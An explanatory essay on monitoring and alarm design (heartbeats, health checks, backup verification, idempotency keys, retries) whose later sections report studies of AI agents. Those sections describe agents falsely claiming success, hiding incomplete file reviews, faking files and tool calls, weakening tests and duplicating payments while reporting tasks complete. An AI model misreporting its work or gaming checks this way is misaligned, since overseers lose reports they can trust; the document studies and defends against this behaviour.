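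Some of these techniques also apply to an agent's approval prompts. Grouping could turn 12 related file changes into one prompt, although a bad change is easier to miss among 11 good ones. A standing permission is a form of suppression, so it should be narrow and should expire. Permission to run one project's tests until the end of the day is like silencing the cold-room alarm during a defrost, but permission to run any Python command forever removes the check on all of them. Delaying a prompt doesn't help by itself, because the agent would wait longer for the same approval.

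Anthropic's tester study gives a rough idea of what fewer prompts could achieve. On a day with 200 prompts, two of them for dangerous commands, a rule might remove 160 harmless prompts but also let one dangerous command run without a prompt. If the shorter list kept people at the testers' early refusal rate of 17%, they would stop an average of 0.17 dangerous commands a day, compared with 0.10 if fatigue from the full list lowered their refusal rate to the testers' later 5%. The rule therefore passes the test in the formula, even though half of the dangerous commands skip review. But more than nine in ten dangerous commands would still run with or without the rule, so cutting prompts can't be the main protection against them.

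## How can a system show that it is working?

A system can show that it is working by leaving regular evidence of finished work, with an alarm that alerts someone when the evidence stops. Cutting useless alarms makes a screen quieter, but people still can't tell whether the quiet means that nothing is wrong or that the monitor has stopped working.

Suppose the wiring of a cold-room alarm breaks about once in five years, and the only test is a yearly inspection. A break then goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the alarm is out of action about 10% of the time and misses one compressor failure in ten. If the sensor sent a signal every minute and a missing signal raised an alarm, staff would learn of a broken wire within minutes.

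### The valve at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water kept escaping. The President's Commission on the accident found that the valve's indicator light showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close it. The operators didn't recognise the plant's true condition, and what should have been a minor incident became a major accident.

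The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, a history by a campaign group, says about 32,000 gallons escaped in the first 100 minutes through the valve and a second outlet. That was over a third of the cooling system's capacity. If the operators had known the valve was open, they could have closed a backup valve to stop the flow.

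According to the President's Commission, the plant had installed the light because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier. The light was meant to reveal this failure, but it showed the command sent to the valve instead of the valve's position. A command is probably the easiest signal to connect to a lamp, because it already exists in the control room.

A sensor on the valve would have shown its position, while a flow meter in the pipe beyond it would have shown whether water was still escaping, even if the valve had not closed properly. Measuring closer to the result catches more failures, though each new instrument can also break. At Milford Haven, too, flow measurements would have shown that the valve's reading was wrong.

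A better indicator light might not have been enough at Three Mile Island. The Commission also found that the operators had never been specifically trained on the danger of water in the core reaching its boiling point.

### The empty backup folder at GitLab

GitLab runs a website where programmers store and discuss their code. A program was supposed to copy the site's database to cloud storage every 24 hours. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains why the program didn't make those copies.

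The database ran on PostgreSQL 9.6. The backup program came in a different edition for each PostgreSQL version, and GitLab's installation package chose the edition based on the database files on the same machine. But the backup ran on a server that had no database files, so the package defaulted to the 9.2 edition, which couldn't copy a 9.6 database and stopped with an error.

Each error triggered an e-mail to the staff. The receiving mail server rejected these e-mails because they lacked the required authentication, so nobody at GitLab knew the backups were failing.

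On 31 January 2017, a GitLab engineer trying to repair the standby copy of the database deleted the live database's files by mistake. He stopped after a second or two, but about 300 GB was already gone. When the staff looked for a backup, the storage folder was empty. They recovered most of the data from a snapshot that an engineer had made about six hours earlier for unrelated work. The site was down for about 18 hours, and GitLab lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

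The staff took an inbox without error messages to mean that the backups were fine, but the inbox looked the same on a night when the backup had failed. GitLab had other ways to copy its data, but it hadn't turned on disk snapshots for the database servers because it assumed the other procedures were sufficient. The backups had no owner, so nobody was responsible for testing them.

Repairing the e-mails would have exposed this fault, but it wouldn't have helped if the backup program had never started, because a program that isn't running can't report an error.

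### Writing a success state

An explicit success state is a recorded, checkable condition that holds only if the work was done. For a backup job, "the job raised no error" is a bad condition, and "a backup from the last 24 hours exists and a restore from it passed" is much better. The conditions in between show which failures each added requirement catches.

| Condition | What can be wrong while it still holds |
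|---|---|
| The job raised no error | The job never started, or its error message got lost |
| The job ran to the end | It copied an empty database |
| A backup file from the last 24 hours exists | The file is damaged or nearly empty |
| The file is about as large as yesterday's | One table is missing, or nobody has the key to decrypt it |
| A restore from the file passed | Something that the restore test doesn't examine |

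A file's existence proves little. GitLab's first public notes on the incident mentioned backups that produced files of only a few bytes.

A separate machine tests a restore by loading the newest backup into an empty database and counting the rows in the main tables. It should also check for something that only a fresh backup could contain, such as a new random number that a program writes to the live database every evening. The test would pass only if the restored copy contained the latest number, so an old backup with a new date would fail. The Fort Totten track circuit had no such protection, so a stray signal passed as genuine.

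The time limit must allow for how long the backup and restore test take. Suppose the backup starts at 1:00 every night and the restore test finishes at 3:00. Just before 3:00, the newest tested backup is almost 26 hours old, so a 24-hour limit would raise a false alarm every night. The owner can raise the limit to 27 hours or check only once a day, at 6:00.

If the test machine itself is broken, the display should show "unknown" instead of repeating the last green result. An unknown result that lasts past the time limit should raise an alarm too.

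Restore tests can take many hours. GitLab needed around 18 hours to copy its data between slow disks, so it could barely have run a full test every night on that equipment. A company in that position could check the date and size of each backup nightly and restore one a week, though a damaged backup might then go unnoticed for several days. GitLab's list of repairs included monitoring its backups, testing restores automatically and making someone responsible for the data.

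### Heartbeats

A success state gives no warning if the program that evaluates it has stopped. A heartbeat is a regular signal that covers this case, because an alarm goes off when the signal stops.

Networks sometimes lose messages. If a machine sends one heartbeat a minute and each has a 1% chance of getting lost, an alarm after every miss would give about 14 false alarms a day. If the monitor waits for three misses in a row, the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, for each set of three heartbeats. There are 1,440 such sets a day, so a false alarm would occur about once every two years.

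In general, if a machine sends *N* heartbeats a day and each has a chance *q* of getting lost, a rule that waits for *k* misses in a row gives this rate:

False alarms per day ≈ N × qᵏ

If the machine really stops working twice a year, the rule also determines how much the alarm is worth.

| Misses before the alarm | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Time from failure to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
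| 1 | 14 a day | 0.04% | Up to 1 minute |
| 2 | 1 a week | 4% | 1–2 minutes |
| 3 | 1 in two years | 79% | 2–3 minutes |
| 4 | 1 in 190 years | 99.7% | 3–4 minutes |

Few other changes to an alarm help as much for a three-minute delay. With 1,000 machines, though, the three-miss rule would give more than one false alarm a day, so a large company might want to wait for a fourth miss.

These figures assume that losses are independent. Real losses tend to cluster, for example when a network cable has a bad connection. The 14 heartbeats lost each day could all come from one 14-minute interruption. The three-miss rule would then give a false alarm every day instead of one in two years, and the four-miss rule would do no better. If the interruption also cut off customers, however, the alarm wouldn't be false. Before choosing a rule, an engineer should check the network's records to see how long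 interruptions last. Sending each heartbeat by two separate routes also helps, if they don't share a cable.

If a network switch fails and 200 machines stop sending heartbeats, the monitor should raise one alarm about the switch rather than 200 about the machines. If every heartbeat stops at the same moment, the monitor itself may have lost its connection, so it needs to send its own heartbeat to a second monitor with a different network and power supply.

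### Shallow and deep health checks

A heartbeat shows that a component is running well enough to send it, which may not be what customers care about. A health check can test more, but engineers have to decide how much.

Large websites run on many servers. A program called a load balancer divides visitors' requests among them and stops sending requests to any server that fails a health check. Another program, the auto-scaler, can delete a failed server and start a new one. *Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing*, Haken's guide for Amazon Web Services (AWS), compares two kinds of check. A shallow check tests only the server, such as whether its main programs are running. A deep check also tests what the server depends on, such as a database.

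Haken gives the example of a network fault that makes 20% of the database queries from one group of servers time out. Those servers still pass a shallow check while their customers get errors. With a deep check, they soon fail often enough for the load balancer to send customers to other servers.

Deep checks can make an outage longer when all the servers use the same database. If the database stops responding for a minute, every server fails its deep check, and an auto-scaler that acts on those checks starts deleting all the servers, although nothing is wrong with them. If new servers take ten minutes to start, a one-minute problem becomes a ten-minute outage. Haken therefore advises against letting deep checks trigger automatic replacement.

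Cloudsoft, a software company, describes a website that repeatedly went down without anyone getting an alert. When the database slowed down, the servers failed their health checks and the auto-scaler replaced them. With no servers running, the load on the database fell to zero. The new servers then passed their checks, visitors returned, and the cycle began again. The alarm went off only after 15 consecutive minutes of downtime, and each cycle was shorter than that. Any rule that waits for consecutive failures can miss repeated short outages like these. A second rule that counts the total downtime in an hour would have caught them.

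Removing a server that fails its health check can also overload the others. If three servers each run at 80% of capacity and one is removed, the other two would have to run at 120%. AWS's *How Amazon Route 53 averts failover problems* describes a safeguard for this case, called failing open. When every server fails its check, the system ignores the results and sends visitors to all of them, because an application can fail its health checks and still answer users.

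On 20 October 2025, failing health checks caused connection errors in some AWS load balancers from 5:30 a.m. to 2:09 p.m., according to AWS's account of a wider outage. The company's remedy, quoted in InfoQ (2025), is to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

Another AWS document, *Failure Management*, recommends deep checks because a simple connection test can succeed while a service the application needs is down. The two pieces of advice are compatible if different checks trigger different actions. A failed deep check can safely trigger the redirection of visitors, since that is easy to reverse, but only a failed shallow check should trigger the deletion of a server. Britain's Office of the Public Guardian separated its checks like this after a check on an external service caused its software to restart parts of itself needlessly. It now has one check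 for each running copy of a program, another for the service as a whole and a third for its dependencies.

Haken's design for combining the two kinds of check uses a heartbeat. Whenever the load balancer checks a server, the server tests its own health and writes the result and the time to a shared table. Every minute, a separate program looks for servers that reported a problem or haven't written anything for five minutes, and marks them for replacement. It may mark only one server a minute, and if it tries to mark more, it alerts a person, because many servers failing at once probably means that the check is wrong or that the failures have a common cause.

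### Failures that the check misses

*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes partial failures at Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. It defines a gray failure as one in which at least one user finds the system unhealthy while the system's own monitor reports it healthy. In the simplest example, the part of a program that answers requests is stuck, but the part that sends heartbeats still works.

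In one case at Azure, a virtual machine (a simulated computer that a customer rents) lost much of its network connection because of a fault such as a driver bug. Its heartbeats reached the monitor through the physical machine it ran on, not through the broken connection, so the monitor recorded the virtual machine as healthy until a customer complained.

In another case, automatic recovery made a failure worse. A storage server was running out of space, but because of a reporting bug, the program that assigned new data did not detect this and kept sending more. The server crashed, restarted and crashed again. Eventually a failure detector took it out of service, which pushed more data onto the remaining servers, and these began to fail in the same way.

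Gray failures in one component can affect almost everyone. If a request has to reach *m* servers and each message passes through one of *n* network switches at random, the chance that at least one message passes through a particular faulty switch is:

1 − ((n − 1) ÷ n)ᵐ

If a request sends messages to 100 servers, each through one of 20 switches chosen at random, the chance that it uses any particular switch is 99.4%. A single switch that randomly drops messages can therefore slow nearly every request, while its neighbours still treat it as working.

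Huang and colleagues say that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents. They base this on experience at one company rather than a count, but their cases make it believable. They recommend measuring several signs of health instead of one, and running tests that imitate what users do. For example, a shop's monitor could place a test order every minute and confirm that it reaches the warehouse. Such tests add load to a system that may already be struggling, and they can't cover every use. Combining reports from many machines also helps, because a bad switch may be visible only in the pattern of reported problems.

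### Who should read the success messages

People soon stop reading e-mails that call for no action, so a daily message confirming that the backup worked would be a weak remedy for a silent failure like GitLab's. The *SQL Server DBA's Guide to the Gitlab Outage* (2017), by the database consultancy Brent Ozar Unlimited, complains that far too many administrators divert all their monitoring e-mails to a folder and look through it only occasionally.

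A company might run 40 nightly jobs, each of which sends an e-mail when it succeeds. If one job dies, the only sign is that 39 e-mails arrive instead of 40, which even a careful reader would struggle to notice. A program with a list of the 40 jobs finds the missing one every time and can send a single alert with the job's name and the time of its last success.

So software should check the success messages against a list of expected jobs and alert people only when one is missing. The list is then the weak point, because a missing message from an unlisted job raises no alarm. Software can reduce this risk by building the list from the schedule that starts the jobs. The alert should also use a different route from the job's own messages, or a fault like the one in GitLab's e-mail could block both.

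People should still be able to look at the record when they want to. After the outage, GitLab published a dashboard of its backups. When the postmortem appeared, the dashboard showed that the latest backup was three days old, and GitLab explained that it had suspended that type of backup while it rebuilt its standby databases. Anyone could see the gap, which had not been possible in January.

### AI agents that report success

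An AI agent usually ends a task with a message about what it has done, but it can write that message whether or not the work succeeded. The message is therefore more like the light at Three Mile Island, which showed only whether a valve had been signaled to close, than like a sensor that detects the valve's actual position.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents claimed success after failing in 9,876 simulated customer-service tasks. A program checked the database at the end of each task, so the result didn't depend on what the agent said. The agents failed 1,730 times. In 616 of those (36%), the agent's last message claimed a completed action, such as a refund, that hadn't taken place.

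False claims followed 45–48% of failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the result. This suggests that independent checking may discourage false claims, but the evidence comes from only one type of task, with 15 false claims. Rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 79%. In a second set of tests, when older coding agents failed and gave an explicit verdict, that verdict was "success" 75.8% of the time.

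These figures are shares of failures, so they overstate how often a claim of success is wrong. If all 8,146 successful customer-service runs also ended with such a claim, about 93% of the claims were true. A claim of success therefore lowers the chance that the task failed from about 18% to 7%, which would be acceptable for restaurant bookings but not for refunds.

Agents' reports get worse as jobs get larger. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 recent models to review sets of files, for example to find security problems in a billing program. All the files fitted into each model's working memory. Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, even though the researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen just one line that appeared nowhere else.

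In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Every model misled the user in most of its incomplete reviews, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

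Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to strain a thorough reviewer, because simpler ones didn't reliably bring out the behaviour. The 67.9% is therefore a poor guide to everyday work. The finding that agents usually don't report incomplete work is more worrying, because the prompts put no pressure on them and asked them to report how they had scoped their review.

Training that rewards agents for appearing to finish may be one cause of false reports. Smyth and colleagues point out that OpenAI had tried to correct an earlier model by rewarding it for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Pressure can also produce false reports. In *DecepEval* (2026), an agent had to cancel some login credentials and obtain an independent check before marking the job complete. Its instructions urged it to report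 success, and it reported success without the check.

### Checking the result

As with a backup, the remedy is to have a separate program check whether the task produced the state it should have, and to prevent the agent from marking its own work as done.

| Agent's report | Weak check | Better check |
|---|---|---|
| The refund is on its way | The agent used the refund tool | The payments database holds one refund for that order, with the right amount |
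| All the tests pass | The agent's copy of the test results | A separate machine runs the original tests on the new code |
| The old password no longer works | The task's status is "complete" | An attempt to log in with the old password fails |
| I have reviewed all 80 files | The report lists 80 files | A log that the agent can't edit shows that it opened all 80 |

An agent can satisfy a weak check without doing the work. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) found that when tools or files failed, some agents created a fake file and analysed it as if it were real. A check that the file existed would have passed. Similarly, an agent that can edit a failing test can weaken it until it passes. Tests should therefore be stored where the agent can't edit them, and some should be hidden so that it can't write code that works only for the examples it has seen.

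Logs need the same protection. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of OpenAI's agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The system that carries out an agent's actions, not the agent itself, should keep the log.

The difference between what a system believes it has done and what it has actually done is especially clear in robots. *From Language to Action* (2026) tested language models that controlled a simulated robot. It judged success by the state of the simulated world and separately recorded whether the model believed it had succeeded. Some models believed they had finished tasks they had failed.

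Advani tested how well five AI models could read an agent's transcript and tell false successes from real ones, and they did badly. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even with a full specification of the task. The models took confident wording as a sign of success, but hiding the agent's last message helped only a little.

A simple statistical program that counted words did better than the judges. When each method could flag 10% of the runs for a person to examine, the program found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. But half of the program's flags were false alarms, and it did much worse on a type of task it hadn't been trained on. The program is useful for choosing which runs to examine when nobody can check the result directly.

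End-state checks can miss violations of procedure. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues in which 27–78% of runs that a benchmark counted as successful had broken a procedure. An agent might issue the correct refund without checking the customer's identity. If the procedure matters, the success state has to include it, for example by requiring a record of the identity check timestamped before the refund.

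Checks can also come too early. A bank may take an hour to record a refund, and until then a check can't show whether the refund succeeded. Whether the agent should retry it depends on whether a second attempt could pay the customer twice.

People then need to see only the tasks that failed their check or didn't produce a result in time. If they were also sent every success report, they would soon accept them without reading, because most would be true.

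### Work that nobody can check automatically

Some tasks have no end state that a program can test. A database can show that a refund exists, but nothing comparable shows that a literature review is balanced or that an essay is persuasive. Advani notes that these methods have not yet been used to study false success in open-ended work, such as scientific reasoning.

A program can still check parts of such work. It can confirm that every source in a research report exists, that each quotation appears in its source and that the sums are right. It can also compare the documents the agent was asked to read with those it opened. These conditions are necessary for good work but don't guarantee it. In the file reviews, 17.8% of the runs that opened every file had read less than half of the lines. Agents that had read all the evidence for a planted defect still failed to report the defect about one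 time in six.

Planted defects can help measure the quality of work that a program can't check directly. Someone who wants 200 contracts reviewed could add five with known errors and see how many the agent finds. If it finds only two, the review probably missed many real errors too. Finding all five is encouraging but doesn't prove much, because five is a small sample and the real errors may be harder to spot.

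A person has to check the rest by reading the work, or at least a sample of it. The record should have separate entries for the two kinds of result, such as "all quotations match their sources" and "nobody has yet reviewed the conclusions", because a single green tick would not show which checks had been done.

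## How does it help if an action can be repeated safely?

If a failed action is safe to repeat, software can try again without anyone having to decide whether a second attempt would do harm. Most brief faults then clear up without an alarm. In the example of the refund that a bank takes an hour to record, a program could resend the refund immediately if the bank were certain to pay it only once.

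### Safe to repeat, but not always safe to do

An action is idempotent if doing it twice leaves the same result as doing it once. If *f* is the action and *x* is the state of the system beforehand:

f(f(x)) = f(x)

Suppose an account holds $50. "Set the balance to 100" leaves $100 no matter how many times a program runs it, while "add 100" leaves $150 after the first run and $250 after the second. In *What is idempotence?*, Normand gives the everyday example of a lift button that calls only one lift even if someone presses it twice.

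"Idempotent" has a similar meaning in HTTP, the rules by which browsers and servers exchange requests. The current standard is *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110, 2022) by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke. Requests that only read something are idempotent, and so are the standard requests to replace or delete something (MDN, *Idempotent*). POST, which programs often use to create something new, such as an order, is not guaranteed to be idempotent. Pat Helland's article *Idempotence Is Not a Medical Condition* (2012) applied the idea to messages between programs. According to the summary on ACM's page of his articles, *Pat Helland*, such messages may be retried, and idempotence makes that OK.

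An idempotent action can still be harmful. Deleting a file is idempotent because repeating the deletion has no further effect, but if it was the wrong file, the first attempt already did the damage.

Something else can also change between two attempts, and the programmer engmark warns in *Faux idempotence* that this almost always happens when people try to apply a change twice. Suppose a program raises a balance from $50 to $100 by setting it to $100, the customer spends $30, and a late repeat sets it to $100 again. The bank has lost $30. If the instruction is instead "set the balance to $100 only if it is still $50", the late repeat has no effect.

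### What a timeout doesn't reveal

A program that requests a payment and gets no reply within 30 seconds can't tell which of these has happened:

- The request never arrived.
- The payment went through, but the reply got lost.
- The request is stuck in a queue, and the payment will go through later.

Sending the request again is right in the first case but charges the customer twice in the other two. Under the HTTP standard, a program therefore should not automatically retry a non-idempotent request unless a repeat is known to be safe or the original is known to have had no effect, according to ApyHub's *What Is an Idempotent Request?*.

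Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking for a payment before retrying can't always prevent a duplicate. Suppose a program always finishes its job within ten minutes. If its request never arrived, it can finish only by sending another, so it does that within the ten minutes. A request that is stuck for 11 minutes looks the same to the program during those ten minutes, with no reply and no payment on record. The program therefore sends another request, and the customer pays twice once the delayed one arrives. Waiting longer works only if the service guarantees a maximum delay, and Li notes that few services publish one.

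### How an idempotency key works

An idempotency key is a label that lets a server recognise a repeated request.

1. Before the first attempt, the caller creates a unique key, such as "refund-order-1182", and saves it.
2. The caller sends the key with the request.
3. The server looks for the key in its records. If the key is new, the server reserves it, makes the refund and stores the result next to the key.
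4. If no reply comes, the caller sends the same request with the same key. The server finds the key and returns the stored result without paying again.

Two copies of a request may arrive at the same moment. If the server looks up the key for both before recording it for either, it finds nothing and pays both. The server must therefore look up and reserve the key in a single step that only one request can complete. A database can ensure this by rejecting a second row with the same key. The other request waits for the result or gets a reply that the work is in progress. The server also has to save the refund and its result together, because if it crashes between the two, it has no reliable record of what it did.

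Servers eventually delete the keys they use to recognize repeated requests. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) describes a simulated service that keeps them for 24 hours. If a refund request to such a service times out on Friday and someone runs the job again on Monday, the server treats it as a new request and may pay twice. Automatic retries should stop before the key expires, and after that someone has to check whether the original request succeeded.

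The key should also identify the action the caller intends. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) calculates the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and the period in which it occurs. If that period is an hour, two separate orders for the same book at 10:10 and 10:20 get the same key, so the customer receives only one book. If the program recalculates the key for every attempt, an order at 10:59 and its retry at 11:01 get different keys, so the customer receives two books. Saving one key for each intended action avoids both errors.

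*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) proposes a standard way to send an idempotency key with any HTTP request, but it was a draft due to expire in April 2026.

### Describing the result instead of the step

Some programs don't need a key because they compare the current state with the desired one. Haacked's *Idempotence Again and Again* (2005) describes scripts that update a database whose condition the script's author can't know in advance. Before adding a column to a table, such a script checks whether the column is already there. Running it 20 times produces the same table as running it once.

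Kubernetes, a system that runs programs on groups of servers, applies the same principle continuously through desired-state control. The owner of a web shop writes down the wanted state, such as "five copies of the shop", and a program called a controller repeatedly counts the running copies and starts or stops copies to reach five. If one copy crashes, the controller counts four and starts another. If the controller itself crashes halfway through, it can begin again with a fresh count.

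An instruction to "start one more copy" is not safe to repeat. If it times out and someone sends it again, the shop may end up with six copies instead of five. The controller would detect the sixth and stop it. Knight Capital's runaway program could not make a similar check because it had lost the count that showed when an order was full.

The loop depends on both numbers being accurate. If new copies take two minutes to appear in the count, a controller that doesn't allow for this delay may start several too many before the first one is counted. If the owner types 0 instead of 5, the controller shuts down the whole shop, and it will do so again if an engineer restarts the copies by hand.

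### From 200 alarms a day to one in 12 days

Many alarms exist only because a person must decide whether to retry a failed action. Suppose a company runs 10,000 jobs a day, each of which sends an invoice to a customer's accounting system, and 2% fail at random because of brief network faults. If repeating a job might deliver its invoice twice, someone has to check whether the invoice arrived after each failure. That person usually decides to run the job again, but handling the 200 alarms takes ten hours a day at three minutes each.

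If the jobs are idempotent, software can retry a failed job without human approval. With up to three attempts, the chance that a job fails every time is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or eight in a million. At 10,000 jobs a day, that is 0.08 alarms a day, or about one every 12 days. The retries add only about 204 runs a day.

Some failures are permanent. For example, retrying won't deliver an invoice to a customer who has closed their account. If such a failure happens once every four days, retries also change the share of alarms that report a problem a person has to solve.

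| Attempts allowed | Alarms from random failures | Share of all alarms with a permanent cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 a day | 0.1% |
| 2 | 4 a day | 6% |
| 3 | 1 in 12 days | 76% |
| 4 | 1 in 20 months | 99% |

The alarm now means that the job did not reach the wanted state in time, rather than that one attempt failed, so it is much more likely to deserve attention. Retrying also delays the alarm. Three attempts over 15 minutes are fine for an invoice, but in the cold room they would use up half the time that staff have to save the vaccines.

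### When retries do harm

Like lost heartbeats, failed jobs often come in clusters, and then retries help much less than calculated. If an accounting system that serves all the customers is down for an hour, three attempts within a minute work no better than one. About 400 jobs fall due in that hour, and nearly all of them raise an alarm. Waiting ten minutes before the second attempt and two hours before the third would let most of them succeed. Grouping the alarms would also help, since staff need only one about the accounting system.

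Retries can also prolong an outage. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. During a brief fault, every caller makes three attempts in quick succession, so the load rises to 2,400. The overloaded service may complete very little, because callers give up before it reaches their requests and then send new ones. It can therefore stay overloaded after the original fault has gone. Engineers call this a retry storm. The problem is worse when several layers of software retry. If a website, its order system and its payment system each make three attempts, one click can send 27 requests to the bank.

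Idempotence keeps those 27 requests from taking 27 payments, but it doesn't reduce the load. The usual defences are to wait longer after each failure, to vary the wait at random so that callers don't all retry at once, and to cap retries as a share of normal traffic. With a cap of 10%, the load in the example would peak at 880 requests a second, which the service can handle.

Retries make a gradual fault easier to miss. If the random failure rate of the invoice jobs rises from 2% to 3%, alarms go from one every 12 days to one every four, and hardly anyone would notice. By the time the rate reaches 10%, there are ten alarms a day, and the equipment may have been deteriorating for months. Software should therefore count the first attempts that fail. A normal day has about 200, and chance alone would rarely push the count above 250, so the software could open a ticket above that level for someone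 to look at that week.

### Actions that nobody can take back

Brooker (2014) calls idempotence the simplest of several solutions that work well in practice, but he knows of no good solution for every kind of side effect and suspects that none exists. The problem arises when a program acts on something outside its own records, such as an e-mail server that doesn't accept keys. If the program records an e-mail as sent and then crashes before sending it, the customer never receives it. If it sends the e-mail and crashes before recording it, it sends the e-mail again after restarting.

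The designer has to choose whether to risk doing an action twice or not doing it at all. Two copies of a newsletter are a small nuisance, so it makes sense to send first and record afterwards. For a payment, it is safer to record first and have a person check the rare payment that the program recorded but may not have made.

A compensating action is a second action that makes up for the first. If a travel program books a flight and then finds the hotel full, it can cancel the flight. Compensation is only a partial answer, because the airline may keep a fee, a refund may come too late for a customer whose rent payment has already bounced, and a correction doesn't unsend an e-mail. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it. The compensating action must also be safe to repeat, or a timeout could lead to two refunds. In Li's test environment, the billing service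 rejects a second refund of the same charge.

Keys and refunds also don't determine whether the first payment should happen, so irreversible actions still need approval. Leaving those actions until last helps, because the steps most likely to fail have already succeeded by then. A program can also wait a few minutes before sending an e-mail so that people have time to cancel it.

### What AI agents do after a timeout

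AI agents act through tools such as a payment service or a mail server, so they face the same uncertainty. Li built a sandbox with six simulated services and ran nine recent models through 25,930 tasks, such as billing three customers or announcing a software release. The sandbox introduced faults at chosen moments and kept a hidden record of how many times each action actually happened.

In the textbook case, where an action had succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action only 0.5% of the time, because they checked before retrying. But they created a duplicate 56% of the time when the original request was delayed. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending the request still produced a duplicate. Nearly all of them had waited long enough for the service's list of past actions to update, but the original request was still on its way.

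Li then changed only the services, so that every action that needed an idempotency key accepted one. Before the change, only two of the 11 kinds of action that aren't naturally safe to repeat accepted a key. Li ran four of the models on both versions of the test.

| What went wrong | Duplicates when few actions accept keys | Duplicates when all of them do |
|---|---|---|
| Action succeeded, reply lost | 9% | 4% |
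| Action succeeded, but the service reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| Request delayed by 90 seconds | 61% | 9% |
| Half of a batch completed | 25% | 0% |
| Network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

Overall, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%, and agents used a key in 98% of the tasks with a fault. These are rates per fault, so they don't show how often agents make duplicates in ordinary use. If one payment in 1,000 was delayed by 90 seconds, a duplicate rate of 61% would mean about one double payment in 1,600. The services were simulated, and every task asked the agent to do each action exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates after delayed requests rose from 58% to 71% among the six models that Li tested both ways.

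Automatic retries did harm when actions weren't safe to repeat. Li added software that resent failed requests without telling the model, as many programs do by default. The share of tasks in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

Mansoor and colleagues tested the simpler remedy of checking for the wanted state and retrying only if it is missing. In their simulation, with faults set to a high rate, this cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% when the agent set up a customer account, and from 76% to 20% when it recorded an invoice. Each condition had only 25 runs, and the comparison agents were told to retry without checking, so ordinary agents would probably gain less. In a separate set of runs, agents that checked and never retried had slightly fewer duplicates than those that checked and then retried (about 20% against 28%). The sample is too small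 to make much of this difference, but a check can miss a delayed request, and retrying can then create a duplicate.

### Who should hold the key?

Keys fail to prevent duplicates when agents leave them out or change them between attempts. In Li's tests of delayed requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key created a duplicate. Of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key, 68% created one. In two other cases, the agent made a new key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries created duplicates.

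Liu and colleagues found that a few words in a prompt could keep one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, from retrying with the valid key. After a timeout, the prompt showed both a valid key and an invalid one. When the prompt described the invalid key as an "Alternative key string", the model retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 trials. When the description was "Candidate recovery key", it did so in only 10, used the invalid key in 11 and left the task unresolved in 19. Two stronger models used the valid key every time. The test covers only four tasks and a handful of phrases, but it is a good reason to have the software around the agent create the key, save it and attach it to every attempt.

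That software also has to store the key where it will survive a restart. If an agent keeps the key only in working memory and crashes after sending a payment, it will make a new key when it restarts and may pay again. Pausing an action can also cause it to run twice. A July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets an action stop partway to ask for something. According to TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask*, resuming the action is a retry, and the tool's own code determines whether the work happens twice. A person who answers a question partway through a payment could therefore trigger a second payment.

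### What this means for supervisors

A supervisor is unlikely to learn of a duplicate from the agent. When Li's agents had duplicated an action, they reported the task as completed in 90% of runs, and in 80% they also listed nothing as uncertain. An agent that finds no trace of its first attempt has no obvious reason to mention that attempt.

The strongest models duplicated fewer actions when a service had no list of past actions to check. In runs where an action had gone through after an apparent failure, they asked a human operator 87% of the time and duplicated the action 13% of the time, compared with about 30% when they had a list. Promising a check could also increase duplicates. When Li added a safety layer that told one model, gpt-6-sol, it would verify any retry, the share of delayed-request runs in which the model asked the operator fell from 12% to 3%. Duplicates rose from 50%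 to 71% because the layer couldn't detect delayed requests either.

The operator in these tests was a program that looked up the truth and always answered correctly. A person asked such questions all day might start replying "try again" out of habit. Keys would remove most of the reason to ask. But Li, Mansoor and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues measured what agents did, not whether supervisors paid closer attention when they had fewer decisions to make. That benefit is inferred from the alarm experiments, where people responded to more alarms when more of them were true.

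### Labels on an agent's tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets the supplier of a tool label it as destructive or idempotent. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post on the project's blog, says the idempotent label indicates to an agent's software that a retry is safe, while the destructive label can trigger a warning before the action. A tool without labels counts as destructive and not idempotent, which is the cautious assumption. The two labels are independent, so a tool can have both. Nuxt, a toolkit for building websites, gives a delete tool as an example.

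| Action | Destructive | Idempotent | Before the first attempt | After a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the tag "urgent" to a ticket | No | Yes | Go ahead | Retry |
| Delete the file report.txt | Yes | Yes | Ask | Retry |
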